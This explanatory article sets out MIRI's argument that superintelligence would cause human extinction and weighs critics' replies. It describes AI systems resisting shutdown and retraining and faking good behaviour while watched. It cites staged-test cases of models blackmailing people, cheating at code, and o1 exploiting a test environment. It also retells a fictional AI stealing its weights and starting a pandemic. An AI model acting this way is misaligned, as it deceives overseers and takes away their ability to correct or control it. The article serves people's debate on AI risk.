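# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that superintelligence would cause human extinction, compared with the views of other AI safety organisations

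## What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is and what it claims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human. It is best known for claiming that such an AI, if built with anything like today's methods, would probably kill everyone on Earth. MIRI therefore wants AI development to stop until researchers know how to control such a system's goals. Many other people in AI safety, including some at the companies that build the most advanced systems, also take the risk of extinction seriously, but most think it less likely than MIRI does. Their recommendations depend on which part of MIRI's reasoning they reject.

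### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the opposite of its aim today. MIRI later wrote that its founders had assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such a machine benevolent and decided that the assumption was wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to that problem, which it called "Friendly AI" and which the field now calls alignment.

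For some years the institute mainly built a community. Yudkowsky's blog essays on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in 2013.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) already made part of the institute's current case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger lay in indifference rather than malice, because people need scarce resources to live and a superintelligent AI might have other uses for those resources. They also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. But they thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage to whoever had it. The institute's main answer at the time was therefore to design an AI whose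 good motives would survive its own self-improvement.

They hoped mathematicians could prove what a much more powerful system was trying to achieve, even if nobody could prove that it would succeed. Nobody could inspect Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and prove that it would win, but an inspector might still establish that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. If the more powerful system's aims were right at the start, it would have reason to keep them while it rewrote itself, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people.

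From 2013 MIRI worked on the mathematics needed for such guarantees, a programme it called agent foundations. The 2010 idea suits a machine whose workings people can read, but the AI industry built large neural networks instead. An automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers in these networks until the outputs score well, and the engineers cannot explain why the finished system makes a particular choice. In 2017, as investment and progress in AI increased, MIRI's leaders came to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added new research directions that involved much more engineering.

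### Why MIRI gave up on solving the problem in time

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the push in these new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans and arguing with other researchers. It judged that most of the field was either working on questions that did not address the central difficulty or assuming that difficulty away.

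Yudkowsky expressed this mood most bluntly on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky began the post by saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable". The date was April Fools' Day, but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:500 earns as much dignity as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1. On that scale it still makes sense to work hard on a cause one expects to lose, and Yudkowsky advised doing so without pretending that the chances were better than they were.

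Then the public began to listen, which MIRI had not expected. OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had anticipated, making the time left look shorter. The models also started a wide public conversation about AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the long computations that produce new models), and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doomsday.

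In October 2023 MIRI announced new leadership, with Malo Bourgon as chief executive, Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board. Soares admitted that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths until wider awareness of AI created some political ones.

Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024. Its first priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its second was public communication, largely in support of the first. MIRI would continue its research, but with little expectation that it would succeed unless policy gave it more time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summed up the change as less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope, "relatively speaking", of agreements between governments. That hope was only relative, because Bourgon's announcement had conceded that such policy efforts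 were very unlikely to save humanity and had defended them as more likely to do so than any other plan MIRI knew of. The obstacles to a treaty that MIRI saw in 2010 remained, but it had lost confidence in solving alignment in time.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in the announcement itself. She thought that the institute's longer-term advantage was in research, and that technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, would do more to persuade government advisers and decision-makers at the companies than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years.

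In the communications plan that followed in May 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it would not soften this message to win allies, because it feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law until it did nothing. It also wrote that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragic waste. MIRI wants humanity to build it eventually, once people know how to do so safely. Yudkowsky and Soares take the unusual view that humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

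Since then MIRI has drafted a treaty and written a good deal for the general public. Of the many documents that make its case, three matter most. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists "lethalities", reasons why he expects powerful AI to be fatal, among them that training cannot prepare a system for the dangerous situations it will later meet. *The Problem*, published on MIRI's website in February 2025, is the institute's standard short statement of the whole argument. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, makes the case to general readers and includes a long fictional account of an AI taking over the world.

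### What the terms mean

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all important capacities, including science, economics and warfare. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would outclass people in the same way at designing chips, running companies and planning military campaigns.

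MIRI's wording has varied a little. A September 2024 briefing (MIRI, 2024) describes AI that can surpass "humans" in every strategically relevant activity, while a later version, MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, replaces "humans" with "humanity". The book, as Kraus quotes it, describes a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and might become smarter than all of humanity together. An AI somewhat better than the best individual expert in each field might still lose a contest with several billion people and their institutions, so the extinction claim is easier to defend for an AI that surpasses humanity as a whole.

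Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Good behaviour is not enough to show that an AI is aligned. MIRI gives the example of a tiger trained not to eat its keeper. The tiger has learned to connect certain acts with the whip, but it does not care whether the keeper lives, so it will attack if the keeper forgets to feed it.

MIRI uses "extinction" to mean the death of every human being. It usually compares humanity's fate to that of crabgrass on a building site, which dies because the builders want the ground for something else, not because they have anything against the grass.

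MIRI predicts human extinction, which is harder to establish than disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. People could survive disempowerment, just as animals in a wildlife reserve may live comfortably with no say in where the fence runs or whether the reserve still exists in fifty years. Someone could accept nearly all of MIRI's reasoning about loss of control and still think that an AI in charge of the world would leave some people alive.

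### The claim and its conditions

MIRI's central claim in *The Problem* is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods and technical understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. The book makes the same claim without the word "expected", concluding that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence by such means, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

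Both versions concern a kind of system that did not exist when MIRI wrote them, not chatbots. Both also depend on the methods used to build the system. MIRI thinks there are ways, in principle, to build a superintelligence without the defects it describes, but regards them as a distant hope that might take several generations of researchers to realise. The claim does not depend on who builds the system. In MIRI's view, a careful company, a democratic government and a dictatorship would all get the same result, because none of them would control what they had made. MIRI therefore rejects the argument that responsible developers should build superintelligence first.

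In outline, MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be goal-directed, meaning it would persistently change the world towards some outcome and adapt to obstacles. Present methods would give it goals that nobody intended. Almost any such goals would bring it into conflict with people over resources and control, and it would win, probably by means no one had foreseen.

### What the published odds measure

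*The Problem* also states that, without an aggressive near-term policy response, MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%". Other staff do not necessarily share this estimate, which does not specify when extinction would occur.

Soares gave a different sort of figure in October 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that the podcast host Nicholas Thompson asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". This forecast has a deadline, and it already accounts for the chance that governments intervene and succeed. Soares added that he did not think the outcome inevitable and was doing all he could to prevent it.

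So the lower number does not mean that MIRI has become more hopeful, and one person could hold both estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of extinction without a policy response at 92%, the chance that no adequate response comes at 80%, and the chance that extinction, if it happens, comes within ten years at 70%. Leaving aside the chance of extinction despite an adequate response, the probability of extinction within ten years is 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 52%. A treaty that looked likely to hold, or a long slowdown in AI research, would lower the 52% but not the 92%.

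Timing is also the question MIRI's own people have been least sure about. In the autumn of 2023, the institute asked most of its researchers how long it would take for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, to arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. In the later version of its briefing, MIRI says it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two years or in five, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away.

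Yudkowsky has gone higher than either published figure. According to Kraus, he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature, since nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, or how the world will change before one exists. It is hard to see what could justify a figure that precise, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. All of these numbers reflect how convincing the people who give them find an argument. Someone who expects AI progress to stall can reject Soares's ten-year forecast without disputing the central claim. To dispute that claim, one has to argue either that a superintelligence built by present methods would have goals people could live with, or that people could survive one that did not.

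## Why MIRI expects a superintelligence to have the wrong goals

*The Problem* makes its case in five steps. The last two are about what a misaligned superintelligence would do to people and how governments could prevent it. The first three are about the AI itself, and they form an argument of their own:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level, so continued development will probably lead to superintelligence.
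2. A superintelligence will behave as though it has goals, because long and difficult problems cannot be solved any other way. It will therefore resist attempts to switch it off or change it.
3. Present training methods will not give it the goals its developers intend.

If all three are true, somebody will eventually build a very capable machine that pursues aims nobody chose and resists correction. MIRI adds that engineers could not fix such a machine by trial and error, as they normally would, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

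### Premise 1: AI will not stop at human level

MIRI begins by comparing the hardware of computers and brains. A modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and a computer can have far more working memory than a brain. The brain uses much less energy, but an AI company can buy more electricity. It can also connect ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could not make the human head much bigger without widening the birth canal, which would have made walking upright harder. An AI could also copy itself in minutes, as Kraus notes in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, while a human expert takes decades to train.

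Engineers can rewrite an AI's software even after releasing it, and a sufficiently capable AI could rewrite its own. Each improvement might make the next one easier to find. The mathematician I. J. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

MIRI takes much of its evidence from the board game Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and in three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI ruin* about its successor, AlphaZero, which did not slow down at human level because it had not been learning from people.

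Go is unusually easy to learn this way, however, because the rules never change, a program can play as many games as its hardware allows, and every game ends with a clear result. A medical researcher may wait years to find out whether a treatment works. Yudkowsky answers that a much smarter system would need less evidence. One bit of information that the system could not have predicted can eliminate at most half of the probability it spreads over competing hypotheses, so twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and thirty bits one from about a billion. People learn far less efficiently. The calculation shows that a much better learner is possible in principle, but not that anyone is close to building one, or that it could manage without slow experiments.

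MIRI needs only a fairly modest conclusion at this stage. It expects weaker AIs to be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and thinks AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. Someone could agree with this and still expect the remaining progress to superintelligence to take decades.

### Premise 2: solving long problems requires goal-directed behaviour

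When MIRI says that an AI "wants" something, it means that the AI reliably steers towards a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings about that outcome (*Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement).

Stockfish wants to win at chess in this sense. Nothing its opponent does will make it play less hard, but it doesn't stick to any particular plan. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish switches to another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves before they arise.

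MIRI argues that any long task in a complicated world requires both the skill to get round obstacles and a tendency to keep going when they arise. An AI in charge of building a power station, for example, would have to cope with a refused permit, a bankrupt supplier and a flooded site. MIRI noted that people who found ChatGPT lacking in goals also found it bad at large engineering projects and at writing a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. It thinks the lack of goals and the poor performance were the same weakness. AI companies have since made their systems much better at long tasks, which customers will pay for, so the argument is no longer only about future systems.

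Such a system would have a reason to resist shutdown even if it had no survival instinct. Suppose an AI's only goal is to get a ball to the top of a hill. To use invented figures, the ball has a 90% chance of reaching the top if the AI keeps running and a 10% chance if somebody switches it off. The AI can disable its off switch, but this takes time and lowers the chance of success from 90% to 85%. If the AI expects somebody to use the switch, and it always picks the action most likely to succeed, it will disable the switch, because 85% is more than 10%. The result would be the same for almost any other goal. Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, which means it is worth pursuing because it helps achieve other goals.

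The same reasoning applies to changing the AI's goal. If the developers decide they now want the ball at the bottom, the AI will judge their plan to change its goal by whether it gets the ball to the top, and will rate the plan poorly. In 2010 the institute was counting on this to preserve an AI's good goals. But an AI with bad goals would protect those too, so developers would have to get the goals right before the AI became strong enough to resist them.

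One remedy would be an AI that accepts correction, which researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI ruin* that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down. If the agent prefers to keep running, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and if it prefers shutdown, it has a reason to switch itself off. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to be corrigible with teaching it arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The AI might learn to give that answer in training, but the exception conflicts with everything else it has learned, and he expects it to break down on new problems.

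*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. MIRI's definition deals with part of this worry, since Stockfish can beat a person at chess whether or not it really wants to win.

Showing that a system would have a single lasting goal is harder than showing that it would be persistent. A language model can explain how to move the ball up the hill and, a minute later, how to bring it down. The aim comes from the person asking. With the right tools, such a system might pursue each assignment persistently and drop it when it was finished. It could be very good at long projects without having any reason to care what its instructions would be next week.

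In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares claims that skill at long tasks and persistent, wanting-like behaviour go together, but that the AI need not want what its developers trained it to pursue. People, for example, want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and among early humans those wants added up to behaviour that spread their genes. Soares admits that he gives "even less argument" for the second claim than for the first.

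In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that training on hard problems automatically produces driven behaviour. As evidence, they cite a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to extract a secret file from a server that had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the system running the test, started the server itself and made it print the file. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not specifically to hack.

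This is good evidence for persistence, since nobody had planned the obstacle or told the model how to get round it. But o1 was still doing its assigned job, so the test does not show a goal that outlasts the job. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to ask for much more, such as a cure for ageing, which they think would require an AI persistent and strategic enough to understand biochemistry very deeply. Over a project of that size, the difference between carrying out an assignment and having a goal might disappear. This is plausible but conjectural, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker without it.

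### Premise 3: training does not instil the intended goal

Persistence would be welcome in an AI with good goals, so most of the dispute is about whether developers can give it those goals. To train a language model, developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's outputs are from what they want. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the network's billions of numbers would improve the score. It adjusts them all a little and repeats the process over trillions of words.

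MIRI says that modern AIs are "grown" rather than designed, because engineers write the training procedure and that procedure produces the network. Kraus reports that the book compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

The loss function measures only what the network does, so training cannot distinguish a network that gives honest answers because honesty is among its goals from one that gives the same answers because they score well. MIRI says developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a network or for checking that it is there.

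Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work out what happens inside the networks. MIRI acknowledges some progress but does not expect this work to solve the problem. It argues that the ability to plan makes an AI both useful and dangerous, and that there is no separate "badness" circuit to remove. Using interpretability tools in training could also backfire. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI ruin* that if developers penalise every bad thought a detector finds, they will get some better thoughts and some bad ones that the detector misses.

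MIRI borrows the distinction between outer and inner alignment from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal to train for, and inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt it. If outer alignment fails, the developers get what they asked for and regret it, whereas an inner alignment failure leaves the AI with some other goal. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because developers cannot yet make a superintelligence adopt even a badly chosen goal.

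Training on human ratings has both problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they rate highly. But people like flattery and a polished style, so their ratings differ from what the developers want. Their errors also follow patterns, so a better learner will reproduce them more exactly instead of averaging them out.

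Raters also could not judge a plan whose consequences they did not understand. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2023, when it wrote that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. MIRI quotes the passage in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*.

Perfect raters would solve only the outer problem. The AI might still learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high ratings during training. Even if it learned to pursue high ratings themselves, a sufficiently powerful AI could get them most reliably by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating system.

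Yudkowsky argues in *AGI ruin* that such a crude process can still produce competent AIs with the wrong goals, because errors in an AI's beliefs are easier to detect than errors in its goals. False beliefs lead to predictions that keep turning out wrong. But if a goal fits every case in training and would be disastrous elsewhere, nothing in training reveals the fault. He concludes that when an AI moves into unfamiliar situations, its competence will hold up better than its good behaviour.

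### The analogy with evolution

MIRI's main example of this is the human species. Natural selection is also a blind process that improves a score, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or by helping relatives. Natural selection eventually produced a generally intelligent animal that does not care about the score.

MIRI expects training to give an AI desires that are only stand-ins for what its developers want. These would lead to helpful behaviour until the AI is clever enough to satisfy them in other ways. Human desires show how this can happen. Sweetness was once a reliable sign of good food, so a liking for it led people to nourishment. Then they learned to make junk food, which satisfies the taste without providing much nourishment. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing.

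Yudkowsky emphasises how late humans' desires diverged from what spread their genes. By his rough account in *AGI ruin*, humans took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and even farming did not immediately cause the divergence. This came in a burst much later, with technologies such as contraception. On this view, a long period of good behaviour by an AI would offer little reassurance if its abilities were about to jump.

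Critics of the analogy say that AI developers have far more control than natural selection did. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made this objection in 2023, according to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they dislike. Evolution also shaped the brain indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole network. Kraus adds that nobody was there to pause evolution, check its progress and devise clever tests. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding, in which the breeder decides which traits to select and in what environment. People who bred dogs for tameness generally got tame dogs.

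Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection in *AGI ruin*. He replied that humans are the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and that people who dwell on the differences give that case too little weight. Developers can also penalise only what a model does in training. The superintelligent equivalent of ice cream would be something that did not yet exist during training or was too dangerous to offer the model.

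He and Soares give a different answer in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website. They accept that gradient descent works very differently from natural selection but think the difference makes matters worse. They argue that the instructions for a human being had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying was safe. The simplest way for evolution to make people look honest and friendly was therefore to make many of them really so. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that sounded like a friend in every situation without making it actually friendly.

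This argument fits poorly with the original analogy. *The Problem* says that evolution and deep learning resemble each other because both find simple solutions first, but the later page says that evolution favours simple solutions "much more sharply". The more the two processes differ, the weaker the human case is as evidence about AI, whichever side the difference helps. Evolution shows that a process can optimise for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but not how large the gap would be if the trainer could see it developing and try to close it.

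### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Most current models do what people ask most of the time, and some observers think this is strong evidence against MIRI's argument. The November 2025 essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes these models as really nice and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old". The author observes that companies have kept training models harder and making them smarter, and that the alien goals MIRI predicted have not appeared.

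Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that they would also expect such behaviour. An AI might deeply want to help people, or it might have strange drives that happen to make it helpful under normal conditions. If both kinds would behave identically in ordinary conversations, even a million such conversations could not show which kind an AI was. Only unusual situations could, and Yudkowsky and Soares find plenty to worry about in those, including models that cheated at programming and blackmailed people in staged tests.

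Yudkowsky and Soares's most telling example is ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions in some vulnerable users. ChatGPT readily described such behaviour as harmful and wrong when people asked about it in the abstract, but still encouraged delusions in long conversations with those users. They conclude that an AI can know what its developers would approve of without being moved to do it. They admit that ChatGPT may simply have had trouble applying in one context what it could say in another. They also warn against assuming that lessons from present models will carry over to superintelligence, and this warning must apply to lessons from the models' failures as much as to those from their successes.

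Critics may ask what evidence could count against MIRI if good behaviour is so easy to explain away. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book offers no theory that data could refute. A commentator in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphors makes people think less of his arguments, but says it does not make them irrelevant to reality.

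The complaint is only partly fair. MIRI does expect models to behave strangely in unusual situations, so it should lose some confidence if they stop doing so. But its most important prediction is about an AI that could successfully seize power, and nobody can test that safely. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to deciding whether a colleague, Bob, should be dictator of a country. Someone might first test him by making him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good conduct would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

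Researchers could test an AI by trying to fool it into believing it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would test only an AI gullible enough to be fooled, and that a cleverer system with a real chance might think quite differently. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes this gap between training and use to be the core of MIRI's case: developers will train AIs on tasks that are easy to grade, in settings where the AIs cannot cause a disaster, and the AIs will then become much more intelligent and have many more options. Its author thinks the resulting argument is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

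Yudkowsky also expects testing to miss some alignment problems, because at some level of ability an AI will be able to fake good behaviour to deceive its developers. He has no idea where this comes in the order in which the problems will appear, so in *AGI ruin* he guesses the middle, which would mean that about half of the problems would first appear after AIs could hide them. His general point does not depend on the exact figure. In a research blog post defending a trial-and-error approach, Anthropic concedes that repeated testing has a related weakness, because a developer who uses the same tests many times will start to select for models that get past them.

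### One critical try

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He means the first time people run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Researchers can fail repeatedly with weaker systems, but they could not learn from a failure on the first critical try.

He thinks alignment is possible, and that people would work it out within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. If they had a textbook from a century in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also settle for a powerful AI that did something hugely useful and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

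Yudkowsky returned to the subject at length in 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, because he thought other AI safety researchers kept misunderstanding it. One of his examples is Viking 1, a spacecraft that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could go and repair it, so they gave it a way to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to help with its failing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had planned for mistakes, but this one destroyed their means of correcting them. An AI that resisted retraining would put its developers in much the same position.

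NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in the 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, run ground tests and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth had exactly reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky says AI developers understand the inside of their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

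People often answer that developers will get many tries, because they will build many weaker AIs first. Yudkowsky compares this to France's preparations for the Second World War. France could lose many skirmishes without losing the country, and it had learned from the previous war when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. But Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected to have time to respond, and by then it was too late to extend the forts.

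He agrees that earlier AIs can teach researchers a good deal but doubts that it will be enough. A commenter on *Irretrievability* recalls that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures, has accused him of often blurring the claim that alignment has to be right on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach nothing about it. Another commenter thinks the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, which the post doesn't settle. A third points out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having a single attempt makes failure more serious, but estimating the odds still requires knowing how hard the task is.

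Kraus questions whether there will be a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that can kill everyone. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sudden leap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Pope offers a reason to doubt that comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die. Humans began to pass their learning on through culture, and their abilities grew rapidly. AI training does not lose its progress this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

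MIRI's premise could hold without a sudden leap in AI capability. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the change that matters is that an AI comes to have a realistic chance of winning against humanity and recognises it, which could happen after years of steady improvement. However, steady improvement would give developers more practice with systems that were nearly that dangerous, and many of MIRI's critics base their hopes on this practice.

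### The three questions Kraus calls unsettled

In a December 2025 review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus concludes that the case for doom depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, what will happen before superhuman AI arrives, and whether a misaligned AI would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that alignment is difficult. Kraus finds these informative but inconclusive, because other comparisons can suggest the opposite. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed from explosives that were already lethal, while superintelligence has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. He thinks the best reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find a solution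 by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus accepts that today's chatbots are unreliable but cannot rule out a system clever enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to use. Neither side can identify the level of ability at which an AI becomes useful for this work or the level at which it becomes dangerous, so neither can show which comes first.

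Kraus also thinks the book underestimates how much the world will change before superintelligence arrives. In its fictional story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as it finishes training. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Real developers have done more testing than that. According to the book's website, in 2025 Anthropic published the results of safety tests on an early version of its model Claude Opus 4, which found that the model lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.

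Kraus expects job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism to alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and that alarm could lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says such a sweeping claim would need its own book.

Even a misaligned superhuman AI might fail to take over, because intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up its network), gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus says that better security at the AI company or the laboratories might have stopped it. Cheap, fast language models could also read everything an AI wrote and watch for signs of a plot. By then there might be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect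 those agents to make a deal with one another and leave humans out, since people would not know how to align them either. Kraus replies that even imperfectly aligned agents might not join a conspiracy on that scale. His suggested defences would protect against Sable's methods, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a real superintelligence could find strategies that no human can currently anticipate.

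## Why MIRI expects attacks that no human foresaw

MIRI thinks people judge the danger the wrong way when they look for the step in a takeover story like Sable's where somebody could have stopped it, as Kraus did. It writes in *The Problem* that people could anticipate a hundred new attack vectors (routes by which an adversary can do harm) and still not have "scratched the surface" of what a superintelligence might try. Defending all hundred would not be enough, because a much smarter adversary would win by another route.

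The unforeseen-attack argument makes MIRI very confident about how a conflict with a superintelligence would end, but MIRI can say almost nothing about how the conflict would unfold. Chess players are often in the same position when they face a much stronger opponent, because they can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Someone watching Garry Kasparov play an amateur has little idea what move Kasparov will make next, but can be nearly certain that he will win. In his early essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that the spectator can predict the win because they know Kasparov's goal and know he is skilled enough to achieve it. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city, where the passenger can't guess the next turn but still expects to arrive.

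A weaker player also cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move themselves. Similarly, to predict everything a superintelligence would do, people would have to be about as clever as it was. So when critics ask MIRI exactly how the AI would win, MIRI can reply that nobody should expect a human to know.

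Unpredictability does not prove strength, however. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Expected Creative Surprises*, observes that an opponent who moves at random is also impossible to predict. A competent player expects to beat such an opponent, and becomes more confident with every bizarre move the opponent makes.

The commenters also discuss a subtler example from Yudkowsky. Suppose that for every chess position he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Yudkowsky would be exactly as unsure of the computer's next move as of Kasparov's, but the computer would sometimes blunder in ways that Kasparov never would, and would play much worse.

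Predicting a win requires separate evidence that the player is strong. Kasparov had a long record of victories, but humanity has never faced a superintelligence. MIRI relies instead on its argument that AI will far surpass human ability, and anyone who doubts that argument has no reason to be persuaded by the comparison with chess.

### Why the real world is harder than chess

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than humans. MIRI quotes him and adds that a smarter adversary would be much harder to outmanoeuvre in real life than in chess.

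One reason is that a superintelligence would have more options than people could consider. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough for people to learn completely, so even a perfect player can only draw with someone who knows the basic strategy. Chess is too big for that. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their heads. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, although the novice does know that it will only make legal chess moves.

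A superintelligence acting in the world would not be limited to a fixed set of moves, as a player in a board game is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine playing noughts and crosses that finds a way to contact a bystander and offers them twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. People who thought the machine could only choose among nine squares would have been wrong about what it could do.

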